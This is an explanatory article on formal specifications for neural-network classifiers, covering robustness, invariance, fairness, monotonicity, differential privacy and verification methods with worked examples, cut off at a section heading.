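# Formal specifications for classifiers: robustness, invariance, differential privacy and physical consistency

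## What a formal specification of a classifier is

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives it one label from a fixed list. A formal specification is a mathematical condition on the classifier's behaviour, precise enough for a computer to check. The idea comes from ordinary software, where a programmer writes down what a program has to do and then tests the code or proves it correct. Alan Turing wrote such a proof in 1949 for a routine that computes factorials (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*).

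Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. Turing could prove that his factorial routine was correct because a factorial has a mathematical definition. "Picture of a cat" has no such definition, which is why people train networks to recognise cats. People therefore can't specify a cat recogniser's correct behaviour in full, but they can specify partial requirements that any acceptable one must meet.

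### From input to label

To a computer an image is a list of numbers. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each a number between 0 and 1. A classifier for these pictures is a function f that takes 784 numbers and returns ten, one for each digit. The ten raw scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers, negative ones included. To turn logits into probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

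P(j | x) = exp(y_j) / Σ_k exp(y_k), where y = f(x).

The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The classifier's label is the one with the largest probability (Albarghouthi assumes there are no ties). Since a larger logit always gives a larger probability, this is also the label with the largest logit, so a requirement about labels can be stated without softmax.

Suppose a made-up classifier has three labels: cat, dog and truck. For a photograph of a cat, its logits are 4.1, 2.6 and 1.3. The exponentials are about 60.3, 13.5 and 3.7, so the probabilities come to 78%, 17% and 5%, and the label is "cat".

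The function f contains many adjustable numbers, its weights w, and training is the search for good values. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write it as an optimisation problem. There is a training set of m examples z_1, …, z_m, each an input with its correct label, and a loss that measures how badly the network does on one example. Training looks for the weights that minimise

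L(w) = (1/m) Σ_i loss(w, z_i) + λR(w),

where the last term penalises complicated solutions. Developers then run the trained network on a test set, examples that it did not see in training, and report its test accuracy, the share that it labels correctly.

### Average case and worst case

Both quantities are averages. A test accuracy of 99% means that the classifier will mislabel about one new image in a hundred, provided that new images come from the same source as the test images. It doesn't indicate which images those are, or how easily someone could find one by searching.

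Inputs that a classifier mislabels can be very easy to find. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a research post from the AI company DeepMind, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) show a photograph of a sloth that a network labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. Adding carefully calculated noise, at most 0.0078 in any pixel, makes the same network label the picture a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. An ordinary test set will hardly ever contain such a picture, because producing one takes a deliberate search, so the failure doesn't lower the test accuracy.

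The same problem can arise without an adversary. The same post describes software agents that matched people on average at finding a goal in a three-dimensional maze. Random sampling almost never found a maze that the agents were likely to fail, but a directed search did, and some of the mazes it found were surprisingly simple.

Kohli and colleagues use the programming definition of a bug, which is any behaviour inconsistent with the specification. A classifier that violates its specification on even one input therefore has a bug, however rare such inputs are. Without a specification, a wrong label only adds to the average error, and developers expect some errors.

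### The general form

Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, write a specification as

F(x, f(x)) ≤ 0 for every x in S.

Here the input set S contains the inputs for which the requirement must hold, and F maps an input and the network's output to a number that is positive when the requirement is violated. An x in S with F(x, f(x)) > 0 is a counterexample, and one counterexample makes the specification false. In program verification terms, the precondition is that x lies in S and the postcondition is that F is at most zero.

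The requirement that the true label keeps the highest score fits this form if F is the largest wrong logit minus the true one. For the cat photograph,

F = max(2.6, 1.3) − 4.1 = −1.5,

so the requirement holds with 1.5 to spare. Suppose that a slightly altered copy of the photograph gives the logits 3.0, 3.4 and 0.9. Then F = 3.4 − 3.0 = 0.4, the label is "dog", and the altered copy is a counterexample if it belongs to S. (At F = 0 two labels tie for first place, which the no-ties assumption rules out.)

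What the specification covers therefore depends on S. If S contains only the original photograph, the specification is one ordinary test case. If S contains every image within some distance r of the photograph, F must hold for more images than any computer could check one at a time. Ideally S would contain every reasonable input, but nobody knows how to define the reasonable pictures of a handwritten digit, and most combinations of 784 numbers are meaningless noise. Qin and colleagues use a weaker specification. For each test image, they let S be the set of images close to it, assuming that images near a real one are also reasonable.

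F can also be more discriminating. Mistaking a cat for a dog is usually a smaller matter than mistaking it for a truck, so one can give each wrong label j a distance d_j from the true label, with zero for the true label itself, and require the expected distance Σ_j P(j | x) d_j to stay below a threshold t. With invented distances of 0.2 for the dog and 1 for the truck, the cat photograph scores 0.17 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.08. Multiplying through by the softmax denominator brings the requirement into the general form:

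F = Σ_j exp(y_j)(d_j − t) ≤ 0.

Qin and colleagues used this specification with t = 0.23 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The specification is harder to check than the first one because it contains exponentials. Most earlier verification methods could handle only requirements that are linear in the logits, such as "cat beats dog" and "cat beats truck", so checking the exponentials required new methods.

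### Testing, training and proving

Kohli and colleagues describe three ways to use a specification. The least demanding is to test the classifier against it by searching S for an input that makes F positive. Such a search is called an attack, even when no attacker is involved. A common method starts at a test image and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction raises F, without leaving S. Finding such an input proves that the classifier violates the specification, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such input exists, because the search may have been poor. Poor searches are common. Kohli and colleagues report that many models that looked robust under weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy under stronger ones.

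Developers can also use a specification during training. They can add the violations that an attack finds to the training data, or they can quickly compute an upper limit on F over all of S and add it to the loss, so that training lowers the limit.

The last use is proof. A verifier tries to show that no input in S makes F positive. It is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if, given enough time, it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may stop with neither, even where the specification holds. It typically computes a simplified set that contains every output the network can produce on S. If that set contains no violation, the specification holds, but if it does contain one, the network may never actually produce it. An incomplete verifier's failure to find a proof therefore leaves open whether the specification holds, as does an attack's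 failure to find a counterexample.

Incomplete verifiers are used because complete ones can take too long to run. Qin and colleagues note that exact verification of an arbitrary network is NP-hard even when F is linear, so no known algorithm avoids an explosion in running time in the worst case. They reported in 2019 that complete methods had not scaled beyond networks with a few thousand parameters. That limit has since risen considerably. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a run of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the contest, on six image classifiers with 10,000 test images each. With 1,000 seconds allowed per image, it settled all but 2,994 of the 60,000 cases. In those 2,994 cases it ran out of time, and the user learned no more than they would from an incomplete verifier that gave up.

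The same competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs one attack and then one incomplete proof method. On the main set of problems, it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. Some of the gap comes from SuperSimple's weaker hardware and from benchmarks on which it has no results. Still, the results are consistent with the expectation that a simple search finds most of the violations that anyone finds, and that proofs take most of the effort.

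A verification method can be sound on paper while the software that implements it has bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tested verifiers for such bugs using 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, trained so that ordinary attacks would miss them. A verifier that "proves" one of these cases must be wrong. The benchmark exposed real bugs in three established tools, including α,β-CROWN. Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the network runs in rounded computer arithmetic, and Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict on cases very close to the boundary can depend on the details of the rounding. A verifier's proof is still much better evidence than a failed attack, but it relies on the verifier's code being correct.

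### Two bounds on the true share

A verifier gives a lower bound on the share of test images for which a specification holds, and an attack gives an upper bound. For a test set of N images, each with its own input set, let V be the images for which the verifier found a proof, T the images for which the specification is true, and A the images for which the attack found no counterexample.

If the verifier is sound, every image in V is also in T. And every image in T is also in A, because no attack can find a counterexample that does not exist. So V is contained in T and T in A. Counting the images and dividing by N gives

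verification bound ≤ true share ≤ adversarial bound,

where the verification bound is the share with a proof and the adversarial bound is the share that survived the attack. Nothing in the argument requires the attack to be strong or the verifier to be complete. Weak tools only push the two bounds further apart.

Suppose an attack breaks 120 of 1,000 test images and a prover certifies 800 others. Then between 800 and 880 of the images satisfy the specification, or 80% to 88%. The remaining 80 are undecided. A better attack might break some of them and lower the upper bound, and a better prover might certify some and raise the lower bound. If a complete verifier finished on every image, the bounds would meet. Even then, the result would cover only these 1,000 images and their surroundings. Extending it to images in general requires the same assumption as generalizing from test accuracy, that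 the test set is a fair sample.

The figures from Ladner and colleagues show why both bounds matter. One of their CIFAR-10 networks has a test accuracy of 83.54%. With every pixel allowed to change by up to 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays correct for 66.04% of the test images and timed out on 6.58%, so the true share is between 66.04% and 72.62%. A wider version of the network has a certified share of only 60.28%, but the verifier timed out on 14.33% of its images, so its true share is between 60.28% and 74.61%. Because the second interval contains the first, either network could be the more robust one. Ranking them by certified accuracy alone would partly rank them by how easy they are to verify.

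The gap between the bounds also depends on the specification. For the label-distance requirement, Qin and colleagues measured a gap below 0.9 percentage points for pixel changes up to 6/255. They also tested a system that adds two handwritten digits and must keep its expected error in the sum below 1. For this system, the gap was under 1.5 points at 2/255 and about 13 points at 6/255. They suspect that their estimate becomes loose where it has to multiply probabilities.

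They then used the verification bound to compare two CIFAR-10 networks with similar test accuracy. One provably met the label-distance requirement on 93.5% of test images and the other on 84.3%, though the true value for the second may be higher. But plots of the networks' decisions on blends of vehicle pictures also show that the first network kept to vehicle labels more consistently.

### Four requirements

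Chongli Qin, that work's first author, listed four requirements in a talk on safety and consistency in machine learning. The first is robustness to small perturbations, so that a little camera noise in a photograph of a stop sign does not make the classifier label it a speed limit sign. The second is invariance to changes that have no bearing on the answer. For example, a machine that sorts letters should read a 7 as a 7 whether the ink is blue or red. The third is differential privacy, which protects the people in the training data. If a hospital trains a classifier on its patients' records, someone who studies the classifier should learn almost nothing about whether a particular patient's record was included. The fourth is consistency with physical law, which applies to models that predict motion. Such a model should not predict that a swing nobody pushes gains energy from one moment to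 the next. The model outputs positions and speeds instead of labels, but the general form still fits, with F as the energy gained.

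## Three kinds of specification: one input, pairs of inputs, and the training procedure

The four requirements differ in what someone has to examine to find a violation. For the swing, one prediction is enough, because the model is wrong if the predicted swing gains energy. For the letter sorter, it takes two pictures, the same 7 in blue ink and in red, because the mistake is giving them different labels. For the hospital, someone has to examine the training procedure itself, because privacy depends on what training would have produced without the patient's record, which no number of pictures can reveal.

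In program verification, a trace is the record of one run of a program. For a classifier, a trace is one input and its output. A trace property is a requirement that can be checked one trace at a time. A hyperproperty is a requirement whose violations may show up only when several traces are compared.

Seshia and colleagues grouped specifications for neural networks by meaning, under headings such as robustness, input-output relations, invariance, monotonicity and fairness, and warned that these headings overlap. They also grouped specifications by whether they are trace properties or hyperproperties, and the same heading can include both. For example, robustness around one fixed photograph is a trace property, while robustness around every possible input is a hyperproperty.

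### One input

A small invented network for loan applications can serve to test the definitions. It computes the score

s = I − 2·max(0, I − 60) − D − 4g − 20,

where I is the applicant's yearly income and D their debt, both in thousands, and g is 1 for members of a legally protected group and 0 for everyone else. The lender approves the loan if s is positive. The function max(0, ·) is called a ReLU. It leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, and many networks consist of nothing but weighted sums and ReLUs. In this one, the ReLU makes the score rise with income up to 60 and fall after that.

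Suppose the lender's rules require a refusal for anyone with an income below 20 and a debt above 40. Every such applicant scores below 20 − 40 − 20 = −40, so the network satisfies the rule. A single approved applicant from that range would be enough to prove a violation.

Local robustness works the same way. An applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 20 and g = 0 scores 10. If this applicant must still get the loan when the stated income is off by up to 5, the input set contains the incomes from 45 to 55. The lowest score for these incomes is 5, so the specification holds. A single income in this range with a negative score would have been a counterexample on its own, because the specification already fixes the right answer as "approve".

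### Pairs of inputs

Global robustness has no such fixed answer. Boetius and Leue (2023) explain in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that the input may be anything in the domain, so nobody knows in advance which label it should get. One can only compare its label with that of a second, nearby input. Invariance also compares two inputs, such as two photographs of the same car in different positions, but these inputs may be far apart.

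Monotonicity is another pair property. A higher income, all else equal, must not lose an applicant the loan. Write x₁ ≼ x₂ if the second applicant earns at least as much as the first and is otherwise identical. Then the requirement is

x₁ ≼ x₂ ⟹ s(x₁) ≤ s(x₂), for all x₁ and x₂.

The loan network violates monotonicity. With a debt of 20 and g = 0, raising income from 50 to 85 lowers the score from 10 to −5. Neither decision is wrong by itself, since a lender might approve or refuse both applicants, depending on how cautious it is. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, notes that regulators impose monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support.

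Wurm's preprint also covers non-interference, an old requirement from computer security. It divides the input into public and secret parts and demands that the output not depend on the secret part:

x₁ and x₂ agree on the public part ⟹ s(x₁) = s(x₂).

If g is the secret, the loan network fails, because changing g always moves the score by 4.

### Fairness, for individuals and for groups

Individual fairness demands that similar people get similar results. As a formula, it limits how fast the score may change:

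|s(x₁) − s(x₂)| ≤ K · d(x₁, x₂), for all x₁ and x₂.

Here d measures how different two applicants are for the purposes of a loan, and K is a constant. If d is the difference in income plus the difference in debt, group membership doesn't count. Two applicants who differ only in g are then at distance 0, but their scores differ by 4, so the network violates the requirement for every K. Deleting the term 4g makes the requirement hold with K = 1. The repaired network still rejects some applicants for earning too much, so it is individually fair but not monotone. The result also depends heavily on d, and choosing d means deciding which differences between people ought to matter.

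Counterfactual fairness demands that the decision stay the same if the applicant had belonged to the other group. Wurm writes it as a flip of the protected feature. If x* is x with g flipped,

label(x) = label(x*), for all x.

With an income of 50 and a debt of 20, the original loan network gives an applicant a score of 10 in one group and 6 in the other, and the lender approves the loan in both cases. With an income of 42 and the same debt, the scores are 2 and −2, so the decision changes with the group and the network fails the specification.

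Flipping only g is a simplification. Seshia and colleagues describe counterfactual fairness as relying on a causal model, which represents what else would have been different if g had been different. If discrimination at work lowers the protected group's incomes, the same person outside the group might have had a higher income, so changing g and leaving income fixed makes the wrong comparison.

Authors don't use these names consistently. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) tests what it calls individual fairness by changing only the protected feature and requiring the score to move by at most some tolerance c. With c = 5, the loan network passes this test because its score moves by only 4, even though the applicant with an income of 42 loses the loan when the protected feature changes.

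Demographic parity isn't a pair property at all. It demands equal approval rates:

P(approve | g = 0) = P(approve | g = 1).

A pair of applicants cannot by itself violate a requirement that a lender approve two groups at equal rates, because the requirement concerns proportions. If the lender approves 70 of 100 applicants from one group and 55 of 100 from the other, it violates the requirement, but these rates depend on who applies as well as on the network. *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) builds that dependence into a logic for fairness between groups. A statement in this logic is true or false relative to a particular dataset, so checking it means running a test on that dataset.

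A network can satisfy the pairwise definitions and still fail demographic parity. Without the term 4g, the loan network passes every flip test, but it will probably still approve the protected group at a lower rate if that group has lower incomes on average. Boetius and Leue note that a developer can trivially satisfy dependency fairness, their version of the flip test, by withholding the protected feature from the network, and that this is known to be insufficient for fairness in the real world.

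### Two copies of the network

Most verifiers handle properties of one input. To use them on a property of pairs of inputs, one can run two copies of the network side by side and treat them as one larger network. Programmers call this self-composition. Boetius and Leue give a general recipe for it, which works as follows for the monotonicity of the loan network.

The larger network takes four numbers: two incomes a and b, one debt D and one group g. A small front part sorts the incomes. It needs no new machinery, because max(a, b) = max(0, a − b) + b, which is a ReLU and some addition, and the minimum works similarly. The first copy of the loan network receives the lower income and the second copy the higher one, and both receive the same D and g. A last node subtracts the second score from the first:

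F = s(min(a, b), D, g) − s(max(a, b), D, g).

The loan network is monotone exactly if F ≤ 0 for every input to the larger network. This condition has the general form of a single-input specification. The earlier counterexample becomes the single input a = 50, b = 85, D = 20, g = 0, with F = 10 − (−5) = 15.

The front part of a specification must be written carefully. Boetius and Leue's monotonicity formula allows the other features of the two inputs to differ as well. Read literally, it would compare applicants with different debts, and only a network that ignored debt could satisfy it. It is easy to omit "all else equal" when translating a requirement into a formula, and even a correct verifier would then check the wrong property.

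Seshia and colleagues expected pair properties to be, in theory, not much harder to verify than ordinary ones. In practice, having two copies of the classifier can make verification harder. For example, if two loan applicants each have a debt of 20 and g = 0, and their incomes lie between 0 and 100 and differ by at most 1, then their scores also differ by at most 1. But a verifier that bounds each copy separately loses the information that the two inputs are nearly the same. It finds only that each score lies between −40 and 20, so it can't rule out a difference of 60.

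Boetius and Leue, who ran no experiments of their own, report that in 2017 researchers found global robustness infeasible to verify, but that specialised methods have since verified it by encoding the two copies of the network jointly. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses global robustness as its test case for branch and bound, a method that splits a problem the verifier can't solve into smaller ones.

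### How hard the checks are

Wurm compares the worst-case difficulty of several such specifications for ReLU networks with that of two problems whose complexity was already known. The first, interval verification, is to decide whether inputs from a given range always produce outputs in a given range. The second, network equivalence, is to decide whether two networks compute the same function. Both are co-NP-complete, which roughly means that a computer can quickly confirm a violation when given one, but every known method for ruling out all violations takes exponential time in the worst case.

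Monotonicity and counterfactual fairness are exactly as hard to verify as interval specifications. This was already known for monotonicity from Wurm's earlier work on rules extracted from networks. Non-interference is as hard as network equivalence. The proof again uses two copies of the network, which receive the same public input but separate secret inputs, and non-interference holds if and only if the copies always agree. All these problems therefore have the same worst-case difficulty, and a developer with a good solver for interval verification or network equivalence can reuse it for the others by writing a program that translates the specification.

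Wurm stresses that this is "a statement about cost and not about meaning". Counterfactual fairness in the flip sense and monotonicity are equally hard to check, but a proof of one is no evidence for the other. For example, the loan network without the term 4g is counterfactually fair in this sense but isn't monotone.

Detecting a backdoor is harder. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants by tampering with the training data, so that any image carrying a certain trigger, such as a small patch of fixed pixel values, gets the label the attacker wants. Detecting one means determining whether some patch causes every image carrying it to get that label. Running the network once can't confirm that a suggested patch does this, because the claim is about all images, so checking even one patch is a verification problem.

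Wurm proves that this puts the task one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of problem classes that most theorists believe are distinct. If the classes are distinct, no scanner that makes a manageable number of calls to a robustness verifier can always answer correctly. The proof covers patches whose pixel values come from a finite list. The case of arbitrary real values is open.

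Wurm argues that exact non-interference is useless for trained networks because nearly all of them will depend slightly on the secret, and this seems right. As the realistic alternative, he proposes comparing the whole set of outputs from one population with the whole set from another, which appears to be a level harder. A simpler repair is to keep the pairs and allow a tolerance, so that |s(x₁) − s(x₂)| ≤ c whenever x₁ and x₂ agree on the public part. This is still one statement about all pairs, so by Wurm's general lemma it stays at the lower level. It is also the fairness condition that Francobaldi and colleagues enforce in practice.

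The preprint's only author discloses that a language model helped propose definitions and draft arguments, and says he checked every proof himself. The proofs for the pair properties are short enough for readers to check too.

### Building the property in

Worst-case difficulty matters less if developers can choose a network that is easy to verify. SMiLE makes a complicated network easy to verify by adding two simple models to it. For each input, the simple models compute a lower and an upper limit, and the system clips the complicated network's internal result to lie between them. A linear function then turns the clipped result into the score. The limits hold whatever the complicated network computes, so a solver can prove a property of pairs of inputs using only the simple models and the linear function. Like other methods that simplify the set of outputs, SMiLE may rule out harmless behaviour.

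During training, the solver searches for a pair of inputs that violates the property, and the training procedure penalises that violation along with ordinary errors. A final phase uses no data and adjusts the weights until the solver proves that no violating pair remains. Francobaldi and colleagues report that training ended with this proof for every model in their experiments.

They tested monotonicity on nine artificial curves, and the fits were non-decreasing even for curves that rise and fall repeatedly. For robustness, they trained networks to tell whether an MNIST digit is a zero. The specification was that if no pixel differs by more than r between two images, their logits differ by at most a fixed tolerance. They compared the results with CROWN-IBP, a method made specifically for robustness that trains for it only around the training images. At r = 0.1, SMiLE labelled 95.87% of 1,000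 images correctly. For 90.57% of the images, the label was correct and there was also a proof that no attack within r could change it. CROWN-IBP reached 99.60% and 99.00% on the same two measures.

These numbers are less impressive than they look, because only about one MNIST digit in ten is a zero. If the 1,000 images have the usual mix, a classifier that always answers "not a zero" would be perfectly robust and right about 90% of the time. The certified share at r = 0.01 was 97.57%, which is clearly better than 90%.

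SMiLE's advantage over CROWN-IBP is speed. Training took 7,717 seconds on average, against 14,138 for CROWN-IBP. Labelling and certifying the test images took 0.03 seconds, against 11.20. Because SMiLE's guarantee covers all pairs of inputs, certifying a new image only requires checking whether its logit is further from zero than the tolerance. CROWN-IBP has to compute a new bound for each image.

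The researchers tested fairness on three datasets, covering reoffending, law school admission and crime rates, with race as the protected feature. SMiLE's models were more accurate than those of CertiFair, an earlier method, and their outputs generally changed less when race was flipped in the test data. SMiLE's models also have a proven limit on that change for every possible input, which CertiFair's lack. This limit can be loose. On the law school data, the researchers set it at between 1 and 5 logits, and a change of 5 logits can move a predicted chance of admission from 8% to 92%, so a network could satisfy the specification even if race determined some of its decisions.

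### The training procedure

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probabilities of the possible results of training. It has the same form as a property of input pairs, but the two "inputs" are whole training sets that differ in one record, and the "outputs" are probability distributions over trained networks. *HyperPCTL* (2018) introduces a logic for probabilistic hyperproperties and expresses differential privacy this way, and *Formalization of security* (2026) also classes it as a relational property.

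Seshia and colleagues don't discuss differential privacy, but it fits under one of their semantic headings, specifications on learning algorithms. Their only example there is a project that used a theorem prover to find errors in machine learning software. They add that such specifications tend to be trace properties, but differential privacy is an exception. In the grouping by traces, it belongs with the probabilistic hyperproperties, next to demographic parity. Kawamoto explicitly excludes properties of learning algorithms. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, lists them separately from the properties of trained models and doesn't mention privacy either.

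A single trained network is not enough to determine whether its training was differentially private. Training usually involves random choices, and *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) points out that the same training set always gives the same network once the random seed is fixed. One run is therefore one draw from a distribution, and the same network could have come from a private or a non-private procedure.

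Suppose a hospital trains 1,000 networks with a patient's record and 1,000 without it, using different seeds, and 300 of the first batch and 100 of the second label the patient's scan "ill". Including the record has roughly tripled the probability of that label. This is strong evidence that the hospital broke its promise if it had promised that no record would more than double the probability of any outcome. If it had promised a factor of four, the experiment can't show whether it kept the promise, because the promise covers every outcome for every pair of neighbouring datasets, and the hospital has tested only one outcome for one pair.

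Even confirming a suspected violation of differential privacy exactly is hard. One has to compute two probabilities by counting how many of the possible random choices lead to the outcome, whereas confirming a violation of a pair property only takes two runs of the network. *The Complexity of Verifying Loop-Free Programs as Differentially Private* (2019) shows that this counting makes verification much harder than the co-NP-complete problems, even for programs without loops. Bun, Gaboardi and Glinskih (2023), in *The Complexity of Verifying Boolean Programs as Differentially Private*, show that allowing loops makes the problem PSPACE-complete, as hard as anything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Both results concern simple programs, not the training of networks, but they help explain why people prove privacy from an algorithm's design instead of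 testing for it afterwards.

A verifier can check a weaker privacy property on inputs. *Verification of Neural Networks Local Differential Classification Privacy* (2023) presents a method for checking whether all inputs near a given one would keep the same label if any single record had been missing from the training set. Retraining once for every record would take too long, so the method predicts a range for each weight, meant to cover all the networks that retraining would produce. It then checks local robustness once over these ranges. This reduces a question about training to a question about one input and its surroundings, but the ranges are only correct with high probability, and the property protects only the labels, not other information someone could learn from the network.

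## What it means to be robust to small perturbations

The study of robustness began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a correctly labelled image that would make a network label it differently. They found one for every image they tried, on all the networks they studied, and the altered images, which they named adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals. Random noise did far less damage. On one small MNIST network, adversarial changes with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel caused an error on every training image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused none. Researchers are still studying adversarial examples more than a decade later, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

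### Distance and radius

To turn "small changes should not matter" into a specification, one has to choose a distance and a perturbation radius r. Let v be the list of changes to the individual pixels. Four ways of measuring v are common:

- L∞, the largest change to any single pixel;
- L2, the ordinary Euclidean length √(Σ v_i²);
- L1, the sum of the absolute changes;
- L0, the number of pixels that change at all.

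The inputs within distance r of a given input form a ball around it. The limit of 2/255 per pixel in the earlier competition results is an L∞ radius.

A linear classifier shows how much the choice of distance matters. Suppose it outputs "yes" when the score s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b is positive, and an input has s = 1. Changing the input by (v₁, v₂) changes the score by 3v₁ + 4v₂. If each coordinate may move by up to r, the worst change lowers both by r, and the score falls by 3r + 4r = 7r. The output is therefore safe for any r below 1/7. In Euclidean distance, the worst change points directly against the weights and lowers the score by √(3² + 4²) · r = 5r, so the safe radius is 1/5. At that radius, the change (−0.12, −0.16) brings the score to exactly zero. In L1 distance, the worst change lowers only the second coordinate, and the score falls by 4r, so the safe radius is 1/4.

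The same arithmetic explains why adversarial changes have a much larger effect than noise. Suppose a linear classifier has 784 inputs, one per MNIST pixel, and weights of size 0.1 with mixed signs. If each pixel moves by 0.01 in the harmful direction, the score moves by 784 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.78. If each pixel moves by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.03. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples too, although people often took this vulnerability for a flaw of deep networks.

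Ideally, the distance between two pictures would match how different they look to people. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, treat distance as a stand-in for human perception, but it is a poor one. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but, for most pictures, is a large change in every one of these distances. Two pictures at the same Euclidean distance from an original can also look very different from each other.

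L1 and L∞ distances are also convenient for verification, because their balls have flat sides and can be described with linear inequalities. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, uses this to show that checking any of the three definitions in the next subsection is in co-NP for ReLU networks under these two distances. His proof doesn't carry over to Euclidean distance, where the inequalities are no longer linear.

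The radius has to be small enough that the correct label doesn't change inside the ball. Choosing such a radius for images of digits is a separate problem. Radii measured with different distances aren't directly comparable. For images with 784 pixels, an L∞ ball of radius r contains images at a Euclidean distance of 28r from the center.

### Three definitions

"The output should not change much" can mean several things. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares the meanings implicit in different training methods. Each definition below concerns one fixed input x₀ with correct label y, and all inputs x within distance r of x₀.

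Classification robustness requires the label to stay correct:

d(x, x₀) ≤ r ⟹ label(x) = y.

Standard robustness requires the output to move by at most a set amount c:

d(x, x₀) ≤ r ⟹ ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ c.

Lipschitz robustness requires the output to move at most in proportion to the input, with a constant K:

d(x, x₀) ≤ r ⟹ ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ K · d(x, x₀).

Only classification robustness depends on the correct label. A network that labels a cat photograph and everything near it "dog" can satisfy the other two definitions. It would also satisfy Wurm's version of classification robustness, which accepts any label as long as it is the same throughout the ball.

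Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with c = Kr, because an input within distance r of x₀ can change the output by at most Kr. The converse fails. For example, the one-input, one-output network f(x) = min(0.1, 100·|x|) is standard robust at x₀ = 0 with c = 0.1 for any radius, because its output never moves by more than 0.1. But the output has already changed by 0.1 at x = 0.001, where a Lipschitz constant of 1 would allow a change of only 0.001. Casadio and colleagues say that some standard-robust models have no finite Lipschitz constant. That is true of functions that jump, but a ReLU network always has one, though it may be too large to be useful.

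Neither standard robustness nor classification robustness implies the other. Casadio and colleagues give the example of an ambiguous digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% probability. If a small perturbation lowers this to 49% and the label becomes 9, classification robustness fails, but standard robustness holds for any reasonable c because the output changes by only two percentage points. If the perturbation instead raises the probability to 91%, classification robustness holds because the label is unchanged, but the output changes by 40 percentage points. They regard the second case as the real fault, since a little noise should not produce a high-confidence classification of an ambiguous image.

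A limit on how far the logits can move also guarantees a stable label when the highest logit leads by enough. If no logit can move by more than c, the highest may fall by c while another rises by c, so the label cannot change if the lead is more than 2c. The cat photograph from the first section had logits of 4.1, 2.6 and 1.3, a lead of 1.5, so its label cannot change for any c below 0.75. If each logit has a Lipschitz constant of 5, the label stays the same for perturbations smaller than 1.5 / (2 × 5) = 0.15.

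Lipschitz constants can therefore be used to certify robustness, as Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed. Bounding how much each layer of a network can stretch distances, then multiplying those bounds, gives a bound for the whole network. For AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, they list bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight main layers, which multiply to about 790,000. A small product would have proved that no adversarial examples exist, but a large one doesn't prove that they do, because the layers may never all stretch the same change as far as they can.

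Casadio and colleagues also trained small networks for different definitions and ran a verifier on 200 test images, with an L∞ radius of 0.1, c = 10 and K = 10. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the verifier proved standard robustness on 100% of the images for the network trained for Lipschitz robustness, and on 65.8% for the network trained for standard robustness. They conclude that training for a stronger property helps to verify a weaker one. These settings favour that conclusion, though, because Lipschitz robustness then limits the output's movement to Kr = 1, a tenth of what the standard definition allowed.

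The Lipschitz-trained network provably kept the correct label on only 34% of the images, so a bounded output was far from guaranteeing a stable label. None of the networks was provably Lipschitz robust on any image. Casadio and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of the verifiers available at the time.

### Why robustness everywhere makes a classifier constant

All of this concerns one input at a time. It seems natural to ask for classification robustness at every input, but no useful classifier can have it. The argument needs three premises:

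1. The inputs form a connected space. Images do, because any blend of two images is also an image.
2. The classifier is robust at every input in this space, with some radius r above zero.
3. Robust means that the label does not change at all within the radius.

Suppose r = 0.1 and we blend a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8 in ten equal steps. Pixels lie between 0 and 1, so each step moves the picture by at most 0.1 in L∞ distance. By premises 2 and 3, no step changes the label, so the 8 has the same label as the 3. The same argument applies to any two pictures, so the classifier gives every picture the same label.

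A smaller radius only makes the chain longer, with 128 steps at 2/255. Letting the radius vary from picture to picture doesn't help either, as long as it is above zero everywhere, because a label that is constant near every point of a line is constant along the whole line. So any classifier that uses at least two labels has inputs arbitrarily close to a boundary between labels, and violating this specification is not a defect. Boetius and Leue draw the same conclusion and list several repairs, each of which drops one of the premises.

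### Ways out

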